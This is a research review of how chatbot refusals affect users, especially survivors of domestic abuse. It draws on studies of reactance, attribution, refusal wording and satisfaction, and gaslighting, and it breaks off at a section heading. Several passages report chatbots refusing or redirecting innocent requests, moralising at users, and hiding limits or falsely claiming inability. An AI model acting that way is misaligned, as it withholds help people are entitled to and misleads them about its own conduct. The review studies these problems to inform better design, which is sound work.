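People feel frustrated when something blocks a goal. Suppose someone uploads a long tenancy agreement and asks for a summary, and the chatbot replies that the file is too big. The user is stuck and perhaps cross, but the reply casts no doubt on their reasons for asking. If they split the file in two and get their summary, the frustration ends.

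Reactance is the urge to take back a freedom that someone seems to be threatening. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* describes later work that treats reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Suppose a man has decided to cook at home tonight and asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe. The chatbot gives him a good one and praises his decision, but adds that he must cook at home every night this week. Even though he got his recipe and the chatbot agreed with him, he may well order a pizza tomorrow to take back the choice.

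Felt invalidation can occur even when a chatbot hasn't stopped someone from doing anything or told them what to do. Suppose a woman writes that her partner's jokes about her weight hurt her, without asking for anything. The chatbot replies that couples tease each other and that she is probably being sensitive. Like Mary's mother, it has treated her feelings as a mistake.

Retraumatisation means that trauma symptoms, such as flashbacks, return or get worse. *Torture survivors' experiences of receiving surgical treatment indicating re-traumatization* describes patients whose reactions to treatment could last for hours, days or weeks. Triggers included lack of control and pain. A related review, *Uncovering re-traumatization experiences of torture survivors in somatic health care*, uses a model in which a person who is already very sensitive to danger encounters a trigger, has a post-traumatic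 reaction and copes by avoidance.

An inoffensive reply can be a trigger. Olivia's partner, in County Durham, used to count to ten before an assault. Someone with a similar history could ask a chatbot for dinner ideas, get a list numbered from one to ten, and feel the fear of those evenings again. The list gives them what they asked for without criticising them or limiting their choices, so no rule about polite wording would prevent this reaction.

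A single refusal can cause several of these reactions at once. If a chatbot won't explain how to check who can see a phone's location, and adds that trust matters in a relationship, the user is left without the information, may resent the advice and may feel that the chatbot has taken the partner's side. A researcher who asked only "how upset did this make you?" couldn't tell these reactions apart, even though they need different remedies. Explaining how to check the settings would end the frustration of not getting help, but the user might still resent the remark about trust.

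### How researchers measure reactance

Reactance is easier to measure than felt invalidation because researchers already share a set of questions for it. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists the usual ones, which come from work by Dillard and Shen. Researchers measure anger by asking participants whether a message made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry. They measure the threat to freedom by asking whether the message threatened participants' freedom to choose or tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them or pressure them. Some also ask about negative thoughts.

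Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, used questions on anger and threat to freedom with 158 people in the United States who talked to a chatbot. Participants imagined themselves in two situations. In one, for example, they had learned that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now intended to have a large fast-food meal with fries and Coke. When they told the chatbot their plan, it corrected them in one of three styles:

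- The direct chatbot told them what they should not do and what they should do instead.
- The polite chatbot asked whether they had considered something else.
- The third chatbot let its disapproval slip out, with an "um" or an "oh", and then corrected itself.

Each participant encountered only one of these styles. Anger and threat to freedom are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and the last two columns show how participants described the effect on their plans.

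| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Plan unaffected | Would change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 27% | 33% |
| Slip and correction | 2.39 | 2.83 | 40% | 22% |

The polite chatbot provoked clearly less reactance than the other two on both measures. None of the styles made people very angry on average, since every score was well below the middle of the scale. A few people did rebel, though. One said the direct chatbot "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", but admitted that its advice was correct.

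Other comments sound more like felt invalidation than reactance, and the reactance questions don't cover that. One participant thought the direct chatbot had treated them like an idiot, and several felt ignored or disregarded. Someone who got the slip-and-correction style felt "like I was being shamed" and would probably not have eaten afterwards. Politeness didn't always prevent this reaction. A participant who got the direct style said "I don't want a technological parent", and one who got the polite style said it "sounded like a parent telling you not to". A refusal could therefore score low on reactance and still leave some people feeling belittled.

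The experiment by Cox and colleagues can't show how people react to refusals, because the chatbot corrected everyday plans and didn't refuse anything. The plans weren't the participants' own, and the researchers did not record whether anyone had a history of abuse. But people seem to feel reactance towards machines. *Don't touch that dial* reports more anger and negative thoughts when a smart thermostat changed the temperature without giving a reason.

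### What users said about real refusals

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals that people had encountered while using chatbots for mental health support. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer supporters. Only 13 of the users had encountered a refusal while looking for support.

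Participants also read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), where 4 meant neither. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for short-term effects (the same day at most) and 4.07 for long-term effects (days to months or longer).

Participants disagreed widely, and their average ratings were close to neutral. The gap between users and professionals is about a quarter of a standard deviation (1.92 for users and 1.70 for professionals), and Tang and colleagues give no significance tests. The long-term ratings are also predictions, since participants were judging a written scenario. The evidence is too weak to establish that professionals see benefits in refusals that users don't, or that the hurt wears off.

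The scenarios probably made refusals look worse than they usually are, because people rarely post about a refusal that didn't bother them. The team searched news stories and five Reddit forums, sifted 2,791 results, and condensed 18 cases, most of them complaints, into seven scenarios. One of the forums is for people with complex PTSD, so a few of the complaints may have come from survivors of prolonged abuse. But the researchers didn't measure abuse history among their own participants, so if the sample included survivors of coercive control, nobody can identify their answers.

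The team then interviewed 16 of the people they had surveyed, six users and ten professionals. The sample is small, and everyone in it volunteered. People with a vivid story about a refusal have more reason to volunteer than people who weren't bothered by one. Tang and colleagues sort what they heard into five phases, running from before the refusal to after it. They identify the users only as U1 to U6.

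The first phase is about expectations. U2 had read newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbot characters, and his friends had told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as something like a friend, and a friend was not supposed to limit what they talked about. When it refused to discuss a subject, his reaction was "how dare you?", which sounds like reactance.

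U3 thought of the chatbot as a tool and knew at the time that the refusal came from a machine with safety protocols, yet he felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him during an argument online. His account is a small piece of evidence that people can feel hurt by a refusal even when they know how a chatbot works. The professionals pointed out that therapists and patients have rules for their relationship, developed over decades, while chatbot users have to guess. Both the users and the professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people came to rely on them.

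The second phase is the refusal itself, which users often attribute to a misunderstanding. U5, a man in his late sixties or older, was chatting about how a single drink now makes him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. U6 was thinking about ways to use a prayer when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses. She responded, "I certainly hope you don't!" The chatbot also offered to talk about fiction instead, which she found insulting.

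These two cases come closest in the study to Linehan's definition, because each reply was wrong about what the person was doing. U5 and U6 both said the chatbot should have asked what they meant. One professional made a similar point about a user who wanted to know where to find methamphetamine. A clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from it, and might learn that a landlord accepted the drug instead of rent.

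The third phase is the wording of the refusal. Users distinguished "hard" refusals, plain messages such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. U1, who has a disability, uses chatbots for company to save her energy for the people in her life. She felt ashamed the first time she got a hard refusal but came to prefer them because "they're easy to identify". She called soft refusals "camouflage" because they sit inside paragraphs that seem to carry on the conversation, and she thought they spoiled the voice that was supposed to support her.

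U1's preference suggests that a gentler refusal is not always kinder. She said that soft refusals can feel gentler to people who are new to chatbots, but she came to object to them with experience. An experiment in which each person reads one refusal would therefore probably miss her objection. One of the professionals worried that people who already feel hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

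In the fourth phase, the chatbot refers the user to other help. U5 felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor, because he had a computer and a telephone and obviously knew he could see one. U1 was afraid that a call to 988, the American crisis line, might bring the police to her door. The professionals mostly supported referrals anyway, because they considered crisis support from a chatbot too unpredictable.

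U2 later changed his mind. "Looking back, ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", he said, and he wished he had listened sooner without getting angry. He also mentioned he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so the advice was easier for him to follow than it would be for many people.

The last phase is what people do after the refusal. U6 switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. U3 decided that the machine was only trying to be safe, but he "still felt like nobody could help me". One professional compared this to a therapist having to report that a client is suicidal. The client is often furious, but the two may be able to repair the relationship. The professional doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

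Across the five phases, the users describe shame, anger, sadness and a sense that the chatbot was patronising them. None of the accounts Tang and colleagues quote includes flashbacks or other renewed trauma symptoms. U1 said suggestions such as a walk outside can be "triggering" for disabled people, but she seems to have meant that they add to the distress.

U2's change of mind is a good reason not to judge a refusal only by how it feels at the time, but later acceptance may not always be a good sign. U2 also said that when the chatbot tells him he is getting too worked up, he realises that it had a reason and starts to feel better. This may be a sensible judgement about his own moods, and nothing in the study suggests otherwise. But a survivor might say the same thing out of habit, after years of hearing from a partner that they overreact. Mary learned to look to other people for how she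 should respond, and a person who has learned this may accept a refusal that was wrong. A researcher who counted every change of mind as a success would wrongly include such cases.

### What survivors of domestic abuse want from a chatbot

Three recent interview studies asked people who had experienced domestic abuse what they thought of chatbots. None measured coercive control separately or set out to study refusals, but they show what people hope to get from a chatbot, and therefore how a refusal might disappoint them.

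*Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (Lombard, Butterby and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews and focus groups with 65 people aged 22 to 69. Twenty were in Bulgaria, thirteen in Catalonia, nine in Greece, five in Finland and six each in Cyprus, Italy and Scotland. Many liked the idea of a listener that wouldn't judge them. A woman in Finland said that when you call the family counselling clinic or the church, they tell you "Nonsense, try to get along". She was sure that "the bot would never respond like that".

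Other participants were less hopeful. Another woman in Finland worried that a chatbot might misinterpret a word and the victim wouldn't get the help she needed. A participant in Scotland said it helps to talk to professionals who are trying to keep a straight face "while clearly being horrified". She found their horror validating, and it's hard to see how a chatbot could offer anything equivalent.

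Lombard and colleagues were planning a chatbot that would use AI only to work out what the user was asking. It would then give an answer the team had written in advance, so the AI couldn't generate a lecture. But the chatbot would presumably have little to offer someone whose question the team hadn't foreseen, and that person might still feel turned away.

Hui, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives and preferences of domestic violence survivors*, interviewed 36 people in Hong Kong between April 2023 and August 2024. Of these, 27 were women and 34 had experienced emotional or psychological abuse. The abuser was a parent in 20 cases and a partner in 14, so the findings are partly about childhood. Participants spent five minutes looking at examples of a support website and a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, which are far behind today's models.

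They too valued the lack of judgement. One thought that being non-judgemental was ChatGPT's best quality, and another noticed that it seemed careful not to offend. They doubted that it could respond to emotions, and one expected it to give everyone a "one-size-fits-all" answer. Several wanted the chatbot to pass people on to professionals, for instance by alerting a social worker if someone's life seemed to be in danger. So a referral can be welcome, but U5 resented his because he had only been talking about getting older.

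*From needs assessment to usability testing* (Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues, 2025) evaluates AinoAid, a chatbot for people affected by domestic violence, and has the largest set of interviews. It covers 80 women: 27 in Spain, 21 in Finland, 16 in Germany, ten on the French island of La Réunion and six in Austria. The women thought that because a chatbot can't judge them, they would be less afraid of rejection and more willing to ask questions that might seem too trivial for a professional. One said that victims quickly sense when a listener is getting frustrated or blaming them, and then worry about being a burden. She thought "a robotic attitude" would be better.

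Others feared that a chatbot would seem cold or fail to notice that someone was in danger. They wanted it to respond to their feelings and encourage them without taking over. One woman used the phrase "Point out, but don't push!" to describe help that had offered her possibilities without forcing her into any. This is a request for help that doesn't provoke reactance, as well as for validation.

Vogt and colleagues also had 669 members of a German online panel try AinoAid. Their ratings were mostly favourable, averaging 2.17 for helpfulness and 2.19 for empathy on scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 93% felt safe using it. But only 17.2% of the panel had personally experienced domestic violence, and the paper doesn't give their ratings separately, so the results don't show how survivors, the chatbot's intended users, rated it. The researchers say they deliberately avoided testing an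 unfinished product on survivors.

The Hong Kong and AinoAid teams recruited mainly through organisations that support victims, so most of their interviewees had probably already found some help. Someone who is still hiding the abuse from everyone might want different things from a chatbot, and might have more to lose if it turned them away. Very few of the women in the AinoAid interviews had any experience with chatbots, so they were mostly describing what they hoped one would do.

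### Why expecting no judgement could make a refusal hurt more

If people turn to a chatbot because they believe it won't judge them, a refusal might hurt them more than it hurts someone who expected little. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared the reactions of people with different expectations.

There are a few reasons to think it's true. People who feel safe from judgement probably disclose more, so a refusal may come just after they have revealed something they have never told anyone. They are also less prepared for it. A woman who has heard "Nonsense, try to get along" before may brace herself when she calls the clinic again, but she has no reason to do so with a chatbot. If it does turn her away, she may also find its answer harder to dismiss. She can tell herself that the church worker is old-fashioned, but she chose the chatbot because it seemed neutral.

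One user, U5, had found it easier to be honest with a chatbot because he didn't have to think about what another person would make of him. After it told him to see a doctor, he felt that it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. This is only one man's account, and there is no information about whether anyone has ever abused him.

The belief that chatbots can't judge might also protect people, because they would have no reason to take a refusal as a judgement. Whether the belief helps or hurts could depend on how the refusal is worded. "I can't open that file" fits the belief, while "that request is inappropriate" contradicts it. If this is right, the people who most expect a chatbot to be non-judgemental should cope well with a neutral refusal but react worse than others to a critical one. To test this, researchers would have to ask people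 about their expectations before the chatbot refuses, because a refusal may change what they remember expecting.

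## Refusals that give no reason or blame the user

A chatbot that refuses a request can give no reason, say it is unable to comply ("I can't open that file"), cite a rule, or fault the user for asking ("that request is inappropriate"). Researchers have counted how often chatbots do each of these and have measured how users in general react to some of them.

### Where each reason places the blame

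In psychology, attribution theory studies how people explain why things happen. Bernard Weiner, who developed much of it, asked whether the causes people give for their behaviour lie inside or outside the person, and whether the person could have controlled them. Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, summarise what Weiner and colleagues found about excuses in 1987. "My car broke down" and having broken legs are good excuses because neither tends to make the listener angry, while "I didn't want to go" is a bad one. Broken legs and a lack of enthusiasm both lie inside the person, so whether the speaker had a choice seems to matter most.

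People seem to know this when they turn someone down. Fang and Zhao asked 100 Chinese university students to write replies to eight requests, such as lending notes to a classmate or working extra hours for a boss. The students gave 777 reasons. They presented 64% as beyond their control, such as an illness or a broken bike, and only 19% as their own choice. The rest were too vague to classify. The study covered only how people word refusals, so it can't show how the classmate or the boss would have taken them.

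In face theory, "face" is the self-image that people want others to respect. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided it into positive face, the wish to have that image valued, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots. Any refusal threatens both kinds of face, since it rejects what the user wanted and stops them from carrying on as planned. Criticism adds to the threat to positive face. According to *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022), a paper about robots, telling people that they have broken a norm also threatens their negative face, because it looks like an attempt to control what they do.

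The table applies both theories to someone who asks a chatbot how to check whether another person can see their phone's location. The replies are invented.

| Reason | Reply | Where it places responsibility for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Nowhere, so the user has to guess |
| Inability | "I don't have instructions for your model of phone, so I can't help with that." | With the system, which had no choice |
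| A rule | "My guidelines don't allow me to discuss location tracking." | With whoever wrote the guidelines |
| Wrongness of the request | "Tracking people's phones violates their privacy, so I won't help with that." | With the user, who could have chosen not to ask |

Weiner's questions suggest that users would resent the last reply most. It presents the refusal as the system's own decision, like "I didn't want to go", and blames the user for it. The accusation is also false, because the user was trying to find out whether someone was tracking *them*.

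A rule is harder to classify. For the chatbot, it is an outside constraint, like a broken-down car. But a company wrote the rule and could have written a different one, and a user who thinks about that may not accept "my guidelines don't allow it" as an excuse. They might then be annoyed with the company, which is still probably better than feeling ashamed of having asked.

### When the reason is missing

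In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, one on requests a chatbot was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests its policies restricted. They compared four styles of refusal, which they called baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found the baseline style, a brief refusal with no reason, significantly more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

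*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026), a study of creative writers, uses the same labels for refusals that differ in what they tell the user. In this study, factual refusals explain that an AI lacks a human's capabilities, opinionated ones explain why it is inappropriate to ask an AI, and diverting ones suggest other activities. One of the eight writers the researchers consulted while designing these refusals said, "If I'm refused, I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable".

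A refusal that gives no reason is also short, and people may dislike the shortness more than the missing reason. A longer reply seems to show more effort and has room for useful information. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* by using explanations that added only a few words. The refusal without a reason was "I'm unable to answer that question", or the same sentence with "I am". The version with a reason added "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information".

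The 599 participants, all in the United States, each read an AI's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were true, some were false and, depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied). The table gives the average ratings for the refusals.

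| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

When refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction by about two thirds of a point. When they were more frequent, the increase was small and not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was itself significant (p = .001).

Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for a system that keeps failing to answer. Repeated wording could be another cause, because participants who got four explained refusals saw each of the two reasons twice, and an excuse sounds less sincere the second time. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. If the number of refusals is the problem, developers need to make the system refuse less often, but if the repeated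 wording is the problem, a more specific reason each time might be enough.

Even the best-received refusals scored below 2 out of 5. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. So a satisfaction score can't show whether a system was right to refuse or whether its explanation was true. The researchers assigned the two reasons themselves and warn against treating them as descriptions of what happened inside a model. A reason with no basis in fact still made people more satisfied, so a company that trained its chatbot to maximise satisfaction might end up with one that gives plausible excuses.

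The refusals in this experiment were all about missing knowledge. None mentioned safety, cited a rule or criticised the question, so the study compares only two of the four values, no reason and inability. The questions also weren't the participants' own, and someone who learns that a chatbot can't answer a general finance question has little reason to feel judged.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, moderated their results. They measured it by asking participants how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". One might expect people who agree with such statements to mind refusals more and to benefit more from an explanation.

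The ratings of individual replies didn't support this. People with a high need for closure preferred answers to refusals by about the same margin as everyone else, and explanations raised their satisfaction with refusals by about as much. But when participants rated the AI system as a whole, those whose need for closure was one standard deviation above average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes did. The difference was not significant among people with an average or low need for closure. In an exploratory measure at the end, explanations were associated with less negative views of AI refusals in general, but only among people with an average or high need for closure.

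This could matter for survivors because need for closure is similar to intolerance of uncertainty, which Arditte Hall and Arditte found was associated with seeing more threat in ambiguous sentences. Nobody knows whether survivors of coercive control have a higher need for closure than other people. If they do, the results suggest that they might rate a single refusal about the same as other people would but still come away with a lower opinion of the chatbot.

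### Why a reason matters when the answer is still no

Explaining a refusal can help even though the user still doesn't get an answer, and research on procedural justice suggests why. People judge how someone reached a decision separately from whether they like the result, and they will often put up with a bad result if the process seems fair.

In 1990, the organisational psychologist Jerald Greenberg published a study of a manufacturer that had temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons thoroughly and expressed regret, while managers at the other said little. Employee theft rose at both plants, but less where managers had given the full explanation. Workers at both plants lost the same share of their pay, so the cut alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the apology,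 and it covered only a few plants.

Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, psychologists who did much of the early research on procedural justice, argue that people take how an authority treats them as evidence of how much it respects them. A manager who explains a pay cut shows workers that they deserve an explanation. By the same logic, "I can't help with that" may bother users partly because the lack of a reason suggests they don't deserve one, which is close to felt invalidation.

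Reasons also help people spot mistakes. U6, one of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed, could tell that the chatbot had misunderstood her because it mentioned curses. If it had refused without giving a reason, she might never have known what had gone wrong. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a woman that it won't explain location tracking because people use it to follow others, she can reply that she is asking about her own phone. If the chatbot then changes its answer, she has had a say in the decision, which people also look for in a fair process. But she may start to see the explanation as a formality if the chatbot just repeats it word for word.

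A refusal can be short, but the user needs to know what the chatbot won't do, why, and whether more information from them could change that. If the chatbot says only "this goes against my guidelines", the user still doesn't know what the rule is for or how the request broke it.

### How often chatbots blame the user

Li and colleagues studied chatbots' replies to 200 harmful prompts, taken from two existing collections and covering 14 categories from violent crime to intellectual property. They gave every prompt to 16 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 3,200 replies. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, and another AI model, GPT-5.5, coded all 3,200. Its coding of the reason given matched the researchers' in 72 of 77 refusals.

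The models refused the prompt in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited an inability. Policy and inability were the rarest reasons, though according to attribution theory they would do the most to spare the user's feelings.

The Chinese students were turning down requests for notes and overtime, while the models were turning down requests for help with crimes, so the striking contrast between their refusals isn't a fair comparison. Most people would probably give an ethical reason too if a stranger asked them for help with a violent crime.

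The 70% figure also covers more than moralising refusals. Li and colleagues count a reason as ethical if it mentions harm, impropriety or illegality, so "People can use details about location tracking to follow someone in secret" would qualify, although it doesn't accuse the user of anything. Their category "negative stance" is a better measure of blame because it covers only refusals that explicitly present the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Negative stance was least common in refusals about suicide and self-harm, but it still appeared in about 40% of them. Li and colleagues find this worrying because people who feel suicidal may already be ashamed and blame themselves, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

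Expressing concern can also imply an accusation. Given a prompt about where to stab a person to paralyse them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused and suggested professional support in case the user was having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues coded this as empathy, but they point out that such replies treat the user as mentally ill or morally deficient. Such a reply may be reasonable for this prompt, but a user who asked an innocent question might find it more insulting than a plain refusal.

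Models' refusals have changed over time. Among older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave none in 68% and 77%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. If users dislike both unexplained refusals and blame, adding moral reasons may fix one problem but create another.

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. By contrast, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, still apologised in 61%. Li and colleagues found no sustained increase in other friendly gestures to compensate, and they can't tell whether the companies intended the change. They also found that models offered to do something else in 55% of refusals and provided some other information or guidance in 39%.

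Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, studied the language of refusals using discourse analysis, which examines how wording expresses values and relationships. The refusals tend to apologise and then moralise, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". This suggests first that the chatbot has let the user down, and then that the user is at fault. If newer models have dropped the apology but kept the advice, their refusals are more consistent but also harsher.

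The newest models Li and colleagues tested date from early 2026, and companies have released several since. The percentages also depend on the choice of prompts, so they don't describe refusals in everyday use, where most requests are harmless.

### How users react to blame

Pasch (2025) studied a larger number of users in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysing 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. Pasch used a trained classifier to sort refusals into ethical and technical ones. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical ones 4%. The gap remained after Pasch accounted for which models were competing, the length of the replies and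 how closely they matched the prompt.

The 8% figure doesn't clearly show that users resent moral judgement, because Pasch sorted refusals by their cause, and a refusal could count as ethical without mentioning ethics. In the study's example, a user asks how to hack a computer and gets "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request". In this report's terms that is a bare refusal, so the 8% combines refusals that give no reason with refusals that give a moral one.

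The refusals also differ in whether the other model could give users what they asked for. Both models may lack live data on the price of gold, and a user who asks for it won't blame either. But when only one model declines to write a rude joke, the user knows that the model that declined could have written it. This fits Weiner's point about choice, but it could equally mean that users preferred the reply that gave them what they wanted.

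Users were somewhat more forgiving when the prompt was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as unsafe, and 7% on the others. Yet 70% of the ethical refusals answered prompts that the tool hadn't flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer ethical refusals won more often, by 9 percentage points for an increase of one standard deviation in length. Pasch suggests that longer replies contain explanations and alternatives, which is likely, but the study didn't measure this directly.

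Research on robots also suggests that a rebuke should be proportionate to the offence. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) describe earlier work in which people found a robot too harsh, and liked it less, when its way of rejecting a command was out of proportion to the command's fault. A rebuke may seem fair to someone who asked for help with a crime, but any rebuke is out of proportion when the request was innocent.

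These studies measure which replies people prefer and like, not whether they feel invalidated. A person can choose the other reply because it was more useful, without feeling hurt. The interviews are still better evidence that refusals can hurt, because a few users described feeling ashamed or patronised. The findings agree that people would rather have some help than none. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that people responded best to general information without the details, but that approach involves choosing what to withhold as well as how to explain it.

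### What might be different for survivors

None of this research involved survivors as a group. Li and colleagues tested no users, so they can describe how refusals are worded but not whether the wording causes shame. Their prompts were harmful requests from test collections, with no set of abuse disclosures. The 70% figure therefore isn't the chance that a woman who tells a chatbot about her husband will get a lecture, and she may not be refused at all. The findings are more relevant to questions that either an abuser or a victim could ask, like the one about phone tracking, because a model that mistakes the victim for the abuser may answer in the moral tone it uses for harmful requests.

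A refusal without a reason may be worse for some survivors than for other people. It leaves the user to work out the cause, and someone who has spent years hearing that everything is their fault may well conclude that the refusal is their fault too. If an AI said only "I can't help with that" to Anna, whose partner kept changing the rules, she would have no reason to doubt her assumption that she had done something wrong again, whereas "I can't see your phone's settings" would give her another explanation.

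An explanation could also show that a rule isn't arbitrary. If a chatbot says that it doesn't give anyone medication doses because it can't check their medical history, the user can see what the rule is for and predict when it will apply again. This only works if the chatbot is consistent. If it refuses with that explanation on Monday and supplies a dose on Tuesday, the explanation looks like a pretext, and a survivor may feel more uneasy than if the chatbot had never explained its refusal.

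Abusers also give reasons for controlling their partners. A man who takes his partner's bank card may say that she is bad with money, and one who reads her messages may say that he worries about her. A survivor who has heard such reasons for years might react badly to "I'm not going to answer that, for your own safety", even though this refusal gives a reason and doesn't criticize her. Like the abuser's excuses, it implies that someone else knows better than she does what is good for her.

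If that is right, what the reason is about may matter more than whether there is one. Unlike a reason about the system's own limits, a protective reason makes a claim about the user, however kindly the chatbot words it, and a moral reason does so openly. Survivors might then rate protective refusals lower than other people do, but rate refusals based on inability about the same. This is a testable guess, but none of the experiments so far included protective reasons as a separate condition.

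Reasons that blame nobody could still remind some survivors of bad experiences. When Bella's former husband kept bringing civil claims against her, the police told her they could do nothing. They were unable to act, or possibly bound by a rule, and they didn't accuse her of anything, but she was left to deal with him alone. A survivor who has heard the same from the police, a housing office and a bank may not be comforted to hear that a chatbot can't help either. Apologies might not reassure everyone, because a person whose partner said sorry after every assault has learned that an apology can mean very little.

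According to attribution theory, people forgive a refusal most readily when the reason is inability. But if a chatbot could answer and a policy prevents it, "I'm not able to do that" is misleading, and the user may find out by rewording the question or trying another chatbot. Most people would be irritated, but for someone whose partner lied to them until they stopped trusting their own judgement, the discovery could do more damage than the refusal did.

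The case against blaming the user is the strongest, although it also rests on evidence from other groups. Tirone and colleagues pooled studies of disclosure and found that survivors of physical and sexual abuse who received more negative reactions from other people tended to have more PTSD symptoms. A chatbot's opinion probably matters much less than a friend's or a relative's. Some survivors, especially those who left the relationship long ago and have had help, may also recognise unfair blame faster than other people and dismiss it. But blaming someone whose intentions the chatbot doesn't know achieves very little. A plain refusal with a reason withholds the same information from an abuser and avoids accusing a victim of what someone else is doing to them.

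## Hedging, partial answers and undisclosed limits

A chatbot can also withhold an answer without saying so. Someone who asks how to check whether another person can see their phone's location might get general advice about privacy, or an answer so qualified that it contains no definite claim. The reply might also come from a more cautious model than the one they chose. None of these responses implies that the user did something wrong, and in the largest experiment on the subject, people minded vague answers much less than open refusals. But people who have lived with hidden rules, some of whom have also been gaslit, may have particular reasons to dislike hidden limits.

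### What gaslighting is

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938), which became a well-known film in 1944. A husband secretly searches the top of the house for jewels, and the lamps downstairs dim whenever he turns on the gas up there. His wife notices the dimming, and he persuades her that she is losing her mind.

The philosopher Kate Abramson, in *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014), defines gaslighting as a form of emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries, consciously or not, to make someone feel that their perceptions, memories or reactions are so baseless that they must be crazy. On this account, gaslighters want both to win the argument and to make the other person unable to disagree with them.

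Paige Sweet, a sociologist who interviewed women about domestic violence for *The Sociology of Gaslighting* (2019), argues that gaslighting works because of inequality. An abuser can draw on the stereotype that women are irrational, and on police officers, courts or doctors who are ready to believe him. The man who calmly told police that he had "never laid a hand on" a trembling woman had this advantage.

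Suppose a woman discovers that her phone has been sending her location to her partner, and she asks him about it. He could respond in several ways:

- **Error:** "I thought I'd turned that off." He is wrong about the phone, and will accept the evidence when she shows him the screen.
- **Disagreement:** "I think couples should share their locations." He rejects her view but doesn't deny what she saw.
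- **Evasiveness:** "Can we talk about this later?" He is hiding something, but he hasn't said anything about her mind.
- **Gaslighting:** "You set that up yourself and forgot, like you forget everything." He uses her discovery as evidence that she can't trust her memory.

An undisclosed limit is not gaslighting by itself. A chatbot that gives vague advice about privacy settings is being evasive, but it hasn't told the user that she is imagining things, and it isn't trying to weaken her judgement. Gaslighting also usually involves many remarks like that, from someone whose opinion is hard to escape.

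Some philosophers define gaslighting more broadly. In *Allies Behaving Badly* (2017, published under the name Rachel McKinnon), Veronica Ivy includes cases where a listener, even a well-meaning one, doubts a person's account because of who that person is. A chatbot that told a woman she was probably misreading her husband might meet that definition, but one that only left something out would not.

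A hidden limit can still make people doubt their own reading of an exchange. After an open refusal, the user knows that the chatbot has declined, but a thin answer leaves her with only an impression that something is missing. She can't tell whether she asked the question badly, the chatbot has no more information, there is nothing more to know, or the chatbot is holding back. Someone whose partner spent years telling her that she gets things wrong may conclude that she asked badly, and someone who learned to expect concealment may suspect it even when the chatbot has withheld nothing.

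When a chatbot has withheld part of an answer and the user asks whether there is more, the reply "Yes, but I don't give step-by-step instructions for that" confirms her suspicion. If it replies "No, that's everything", it has lied to her. "You may be reading too much into this" also denies the omission, and it blames her perception for noticing it. That reply would give her the same reason to distrust herself as gaslighting does, even though the system lacks a gaslighter's motive.

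### The experiment that favours vague answers

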